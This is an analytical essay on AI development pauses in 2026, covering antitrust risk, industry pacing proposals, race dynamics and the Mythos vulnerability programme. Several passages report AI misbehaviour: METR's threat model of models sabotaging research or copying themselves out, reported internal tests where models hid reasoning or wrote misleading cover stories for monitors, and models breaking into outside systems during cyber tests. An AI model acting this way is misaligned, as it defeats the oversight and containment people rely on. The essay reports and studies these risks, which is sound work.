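Arguing that a joint pause is for safety may not protect developers under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A pause that starts with a failed test and ends with a repair is much narrower than a permanent ban on price competition, and Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks. But a company's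 lawyers also have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

AI developers faced their first lawsuit over a slowdown before they had made any formal pact. By 20 September 2026, eight days after Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). The case may well fail, because executives who praise the same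 essay haven't necessarily agreed to anything, but it still gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing a slowdown at all.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as narrow, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes the companies' request as broad. According to Koenig, the Trump administration thinks the companies want to protect their market position, and some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share that worry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

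Lawyers disagree about how much the companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing protections, such as those in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, cover pacing agreements only partly. Both can be right, because sharing research on safeguards is much easier to defend than agreeing when to release a product.

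The government could reduce the uncertainty without giving a general exemption. An earlier article by Felstead in Lawfare suggests a safe harbour modelled on the one that already lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could use the inquiry to say which kinds of pause they would judge under the rule of reason.

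Alaga and Schuett suggest another approach that developers could try now. Each developer promises to pause, without discussing it with the others, and an auditor passes on news of any failed test. This gives less assurance than a contract, but it is better than saying nothing. If the promises are public and specific, each developer can at least judge how likely its rivals are to keep theirs.

### The proposals of 2026

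In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that the company expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The essay, which Felstead quotes, adds that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". None of the four main proposals that followed has settled all three.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not promise to slow down. Axios quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who went further, saying that developers had to coordinate on slowing down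 "to survive". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Any single company could stop its own work, but the payoff table shows that it would be worse off if it stopped alone.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps: embedding evaluators in every leading company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step would include common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The evaluators would make it possible to check whether companies kept their agreements. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller.

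Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei said in November he wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun by waiting 14 days, with an exception for safety work. The wait doesn't depend on a bad test result, so it would still apply if the tests missed a danger, and it gives evaluators time to find one.

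In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki asked developers to commit not to cross a shared limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test data, which is its internal code. Lower values are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the figures can be converted into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token.

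| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what abilities the next range will bring, or whether anyone is testing for them. This uncertainty is the best argument for his limit, because a dangerous-capability evaluation can find only the dangers that someone thought to look for. But it also makes the limit hard to set, since nobody knows which value is dangerous.

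He also admits that developers' figures are hard to compare because they are based on different data. Another problem he concedes is that perplexity doesn't reflect some advances. Letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer just short of the limit could keep improving its models that way. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. An independent auditor could test every developer's model on the same secret set of text, which would help with both comparison and verification.

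In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. He also quotes a METR employee who isn't sure perplexity is the right basis for a slowdown but prefers it to computing power. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so a limit on computing alone would gradually stop working.

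OpenAI made the idea company policy eight days later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the proposal described earlier for shared thresholds and proven safeguards. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI gave its September training pause as an example of why common standards are needed. It had accepted the competitive disadvantage of pausing without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

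| Proposal | What would trigger a slowdown | Who would check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July) | Not specified | Not specified | Nearly everything, since the letter asks for tools |
| Amodei (September) | Progress faster than an agreed limit | Embedded evaluators | Most of the limits, and whether companies may lawfully agree on them |
| Pachocki (22 November) | An agreed level of perplexity, with other measurements | Not specified | The level, and the exact monitoring milestone |
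| OpenAI (30 November) | Each agreed capability threshold | Not specified | Enforcement and the role of governments |

OpenAI's proposal is the closest of the four to coordinated pausing, because developers would halt based on a measurement and resume once safeguards were proven. However, each developer would stop when its own model reached a threshold, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer may have to stop because of another developer's model. OpenAI's version is easier to accept and less likely to spread a false alarm across the industry, but it does less about a rival that is slightly behind and close to the same danger.

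### Does slowing the careful help the careless?

Critics of a slowdown argue that the companies willing to wait are the ones the public should want in the lead. Larsen and colleagues replied in 2022 that the most careful developers were probably more than six months ahead of less careful ones, so they could wait without falling behind. They also thought that outside audits could spread to new developers, and that very convincing tests might slow several companies at once. But they conceded that slowing only the most cautious developers could do harm if a few very large projects were competing for the lead. Larsen called the critics' objection the strongest argument against trying to buy time.

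The race of 2026 looks much like the case they were worried about. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If rivals keep up their pace, Anthropic's six-week training delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers, and would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. On these figures, the objection applies more strongly to American competitors than to Chinese ones, though politicians usually raise it about China.

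In 2023, Alaga and Schuett gave three reasons not to worry much about China. They expected that pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, that American export controls would limit the supply of chips, and that Chinese companies would avoid building advanced language models for fear of their own government. The prediction about short pauses has held up, since the 2026 delays lasted days or weeks. The prediction that Chinese companies would hold back looks wrong now that Chinese models are within a year of American ones.

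When one developer held back, its rivals mostly carried on. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 during the hold on Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic stopped only some of its work during OpenAI's August pause. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on a coding agent index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. Both companies' leaders had endorsed versions of Amodei's call to slow down in September.

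None of this shows that a rival sped up because a competitor was waiting. Google must have started work on its autumn models well before Anthropic announced its delays on 30 November, and its new models may have had good safeguards. The evidence about Chinese developers is even weaker, because a single estimate of how far they trail the leaders can't show whether they narrowed the gap during the American pauses. However, public support for slowing down did not stop companies from launching new models.

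Amodei argues that a careful company can influence its rivals without any agreement. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits his account. But letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up weeks of a lead, so rivals may copy only the easier precautions.

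Cooperation with China has barely started. The White House has set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either government could use it to warn the other about a failed test, as coordinated pausing would require, but neither seems to have promised to stop anything after such a warning.

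## What does a delay buy, and can the strategy do harm?

Even if rivals hold back too, a delay makes people safer only if someone uses the time well. In 2022 Larsen and colleagues argued that extra time is most useful in the last stretch before a dangerous system exists, which they called "end time". They described a scenario in which a developer finds misbehaviour in its model and warns the others, giving everyone working on AI safety extra months.

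### Is late time worth more?

Larsen and colleagues expected the field to have more researchers by then, and a better understanding of the problem. AI systems could help with safety research, which might make a year of that research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. Researchers would also know roughly how the dangerous system would be built, so they could design safeguards for that system rather than for AI in general.

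The first two reasons don't really favour late delays over early ones. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away and the field grows by 20 researchers a year whatever developers do. A one-year delay adds a sixth year, when the field is at its largest, whether the delay comes now or at the end. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that slowing AI progress in general also brings these benefits, and that only AI help and known designs are specific to end time.

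There is an exception if people move into safety work because the models have become alarming. The size of the field then depends on how capable the models are, so late months are worth more. Something like this happened at Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, besides the 100 or more people mentioned earlier, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Delaying training also frees such people, who would otherwise be busy with the next run.

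Better models also give researchers more to study. Amodei said the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about problems like deception, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. By September 2026 he was calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. But he also admitted that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). With so much left to learn, the short delays of 2026 can have added only a little to that understanding.

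AI help is the most important reason, and the hardest to check. If the five-to-tenfold estimate were right, Anthropic's six-week training delay could allow as much safety research as 30 to 60 weeks at the 2022 pace. But AI also speeds up capability research, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress suggests, and Larsen and colleagues made their argument conditional on this point. Extra time late in AI development is especially valuable if AI helps safety research more than capability research, or if developers can keep delaying once they have such help.

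The five-to-tenfold figure was also a guess, and the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR is evidence against it. Researchers can't fully trust safety work by a model that may be misleading them, so people have to check it, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

Knowing how the dangerous system will work is an advantage, but it may not last. Many developers now monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), researchers describe advanced models that reach complex conclusions while showing less of their work. If that continues, a year spent improving this kind of monitoring could lose much of its value. A safety researcher in 2022 would have had even less idea what to prepare for, so time gained later still looks better in this respect.

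Larsen and colleagues mentioned another benefit of any delay, which is that it gives more time for research that has to happen in sequence. Each step depends on the result of the last, so hiring more people doesn't speed it up much. The organisations that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview found that fixing software works the same way.

### The defenders' head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill and gave defenders access first. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports about 50 organisations with access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

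By late May, Anthropic and its partners had already identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Singh. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found in an older version with another Claude model. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos built an exploit that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw.

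Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It found 23,019 issues and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of these serious findings. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. If the same share holds for the unchecked findings, the scan found about 3,900 serious flaws.

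Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75 of them, about one in seven. A fix took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 less than three weeks after publishing these figures.

The gap between findings and fixes then widened. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, or roughly 190 new findings a day and one new fix every four days. Some findings were also poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they received.

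Poireault (2026) reported the figure of 217 fixes in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, but it understates what the head start achieved. Mozilla alone reported more fixes than that, so Anthropic's ledger evidently leaves out much of what its partners fixed in their own code. Maintainers may also fix flaws without anyone updating the ledger. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has some interest in the comparison. Even so, it seems clear that large companies with their own security teams benefited much more than volunteers who maintain open-source software.

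Fixing vulnerabilities is much slower than finding them, so extra weeks are useful mainly if maintainers get more help with fixes. Anthropic recognised this and arranged support for them through the Open Source Security Foundation. Publishing a fix also carries a risk. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance told TechTarget that a patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for an exploit, which they can use against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

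Defenders kept some of their head start after June because Fable 5 had filters, but the head start had always been partial because GPT-5.5 was already public. Their advantage therefore depended on two companies' filters as well as on Anthropic's restriction.

Anthropic's later training delay gave it time for different work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic began requiring its most sensitive models to run on computing clusters with tightly limited access. It was also reviewing its training environments and data, and replacing outside software with its own where it could. Small-scale research continued. The 18,000 internal security fixes aren't broken down by severity, so it's hard to tell how much safer they made the company.

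### A model can be dangerous before release

Delaying general release mainly protects the public from misuse by customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this is the wrong protection against several of the most serious risks. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger their users, but a powerful AI model can endanger everyone else while it is still inside the company.

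METR gives three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights. Employees could misuse the model, for example for ideological reasons. Or the model could pursue its own goals by sabotaging research, copying itself out of the company or persuading people to help it. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from sale or stop its staff from using it, but as long as the weights exist, someone could steal them.

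In 2025, the risk that a model could do harm before its release was mostly a concern about the future. But an unreleased model then took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and any delay in its release did not protect the company. OpenAI also paused the internal deployment of a long-running model in 2026, which would make little sense if keeping a model from the public were enough to prevent harm.

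METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and forecast the abilities of the next model before training it. It also recommends that developers secure the weights of current models before building more powerful ones, monitor internal use, and disclose dangerous abilities even in models they haven't released. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but says developers and evaluators had concentrated on it and neglected these other measures.

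Mills, reporting for Axios, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

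Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the problem. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and six days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused general releases of new frontier models.

One option under debate is to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and perhaps sell outsiders only products built with them. That would delay general release for as long as possible, but all three dangers METR describes would remain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The public would also know less about what the models can do and have less chance to prepare.

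Some campaigners conclude that the rules should cover development. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the 2022 posts, has moved in this direction too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose proposals he co-wrote, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. It adds that slower American development would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Delaying only a model's release gives less protection, because it stops Chinese companies from learning from the model's answers but doesn't stop anyone from stealing it.

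### The 14-day wait

An unreleased model can also help build its successor. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe for internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

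The law Amodei wants would set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He also said Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

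How much a 14-day delay would slow a developer depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which staff can keep using. Suppose research goes 1.8 times as fast with the old model as it does without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. During the delay, staff do the equivalent of 25.2 days of unaided work instead of 28. They can make up the missing 2.8 days of work in 1.4 days once they have the new model. If the new model were a bigger improvement, the delay would lose them much more time.

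| Length of the wait | Time lost if the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 2 times | Time lost if it rises from 2 to 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 9 days | 45 days |

When improvements are small, the wait hardly slows research. Its main value is that it gives people two weeks to examine the new model before it starts to shape the next one. If self-improvement ever became fully automatic, the wait would matter much more, because it would limit the number of model generations to 26 a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

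Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that a company would want to stretch the exemption for safety research, and Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. Better training environments, for example, could improve both a model's behaviour and its skills. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises a more general problem with speed limits on self-improvement. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because other countries could detect only the atmospheric ones from a distance.

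These objections are weaker against a fixed wait than against a limit on the rate of progress. An embedded evaluator could check access records to see who used a model and when, which is much easier than measuring how fast a company is improving its AI. The evaluator would still have to judge what the work was for, which could be hard when one experiment serves both purposes.

### Do tests help to build better models?

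Some people think tests and demonstrations do harm even when they delay a release, partly because the skills involved are useful to developers. The software that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting flaws also showed how to get more out of the model. Developers can also use a published test as a training target.

Outside evaluators' work could help developers draw more out of their models, but it probably adds little because developers already employ many people to do this for commercial reasons. Wasil thought this was the least likely way for the strategy to fail. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping tasks and methods private, though this makes it harder for others to check their results.

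Habryka, the commenter who doubted the 2022 strategy, worried less about its methods than about people going to work for AI developers. He wrote that many talented people had done so to gain influence and trust, and that the main effect had been faster progress. Another commenter replied that none of the proposals in the first post involved joining OpenAI to change it from within. The second post, however, did suggest joining developers' safety and governance teams. Outside evaluators such as METR avoid most of this problem because they can examine models without helping to build them.

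Cyber evaluations have also caused harm directly, as in the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Models that would do this in a test would probably have done it somewhere else sooner or later, but the victims gained nothing from being part of someone else's test. Anyone who calls for more testing should also want test environments to be much better isolated from outside systems.

### Who has to prove what?

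Waiting for a test to reveal danger means treating a model as safe until then. People who fear the model must then prove it is dangerous, although the developer has most of the evidence. Other industries often do the opposite. METR points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the technology.

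Safety cases and "cannot rule out" decisions partly address this objection. But a strict requirement to prove safety would amount to a ban for now, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave, so anyone who wants careful development to continue needs a standard that a good developer can meet. Whatever the standard, the burden of proof should be heavier where more of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

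A related criticism is that promises to stop later replace stopping now. If-then commitments are popular with companies partly because they require no immediate sacrifice. A company can agree to stop once a test shows danger, expecting that it can argue each time that the evidence isn't strong enough yet. If a test does show danger, everyone involved will look for the smallest fix that lets work resume, when the right conclusion might be that the whole method of building the models is unsafe.

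Some of the record supports this. Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for its next safety level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had published general capability thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Most of the 2026 delays also ended after weeks, with better safeguards but the same approach to training. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while its next pretraining run was on hold.

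The best reply is that no developer was offering to stop. None paused after the open letter of 2023, so a conditional promise may have achieved more than an unconditional demand. Conditional promises have also led companies to build safeguards and monitoring they might otherwise have neglected. And they haven't ended the campaign for stronger measures, such as the ban that Casar and Sanders propose.

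The reply fails if politicians or the public come to think the promises have dealt with the problem. A developer could help prevent this by saying clearly what it would support if others joined in. thezvi wants Amodei, who rejects a pause, to say whether he would favour an indefinite one that included every relevant country and company. People should know whether his objection is about coordination or whether he would reject even that pause for other reasons.

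### Does a delay store up a bigger jump?

Alaga and Schuett feared a bigger jump in capabilities after a pause. Such a jump would leave people with less experience of anything like the new model. The size of the jump depends on the length of the delay. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and developers continue to make all of that progress internally, a six-week delay makes the next step about 1.3 times as large, a nine-week delay 1.4 times, and a one-year delay eight times.

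The short delays of 2026 probably didn't add much to the jump in capability that the public faces when a model is released. Delaying release alone for a long time would be more worrying, especially if the developer kept using the model to speed up its own research. METR gives the example of image generators. People who know that AI can produce realistic pictures of anything can learn to distrust such pictures, but if a company keeps the ability secret, the public will be unprepared when someone first misuses it. Delaying training adds less to the jump than delaying release, because the more capable model doesn't exist yet. A developer can also reduce the jump by publishing what an unreleased model can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

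### Can warnings discredit the concern?

Critics of the 2022 posts also feared that clumsy outreach would make people take AI risk less seriously. Habryka thought that people seeking political influence would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, which would drive away honest colleagues and confuse everyone about what the problem was. He also warned that social movements sometimes achieve the opposite of what they want, citing environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power.

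Larsen and colleagues agreed that low-quality outreach could do damage. They wanted outreach to come from people who understood the technical arguments well and could see other points of view. They also hoped to learn from it, because researchers at AI developers might point out mistakes in the case for worrying.

One commenter asked why, with the world at stake, safety advocates shouldn't give up a little honesty to gain power and become honest again afterwards. Habryka replied that once a group has money and influence, people will try to manipulate it, and clear thinking is its main protection. He also thought each small compromise makes the next one easier. Honesty has practical value too, because a test result can persuade a developer or a government only if they trust whoever reports it.

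Past warnings have already reduced that trust. *Same Song, New Ticker* says its writer has been hearing that AI is too dangerous since 2019. That year, OpenAI held back GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. After Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview, VulnCheck called the project's findings underwhelming and noted that only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic had been exploited in real attacks. That number is hard to interpret, because a successful head start would also lead to few attacks. An organisation that announces such a danger could say beforehand what it expects to happen without a delay, so others can later judge whether the warning was right.
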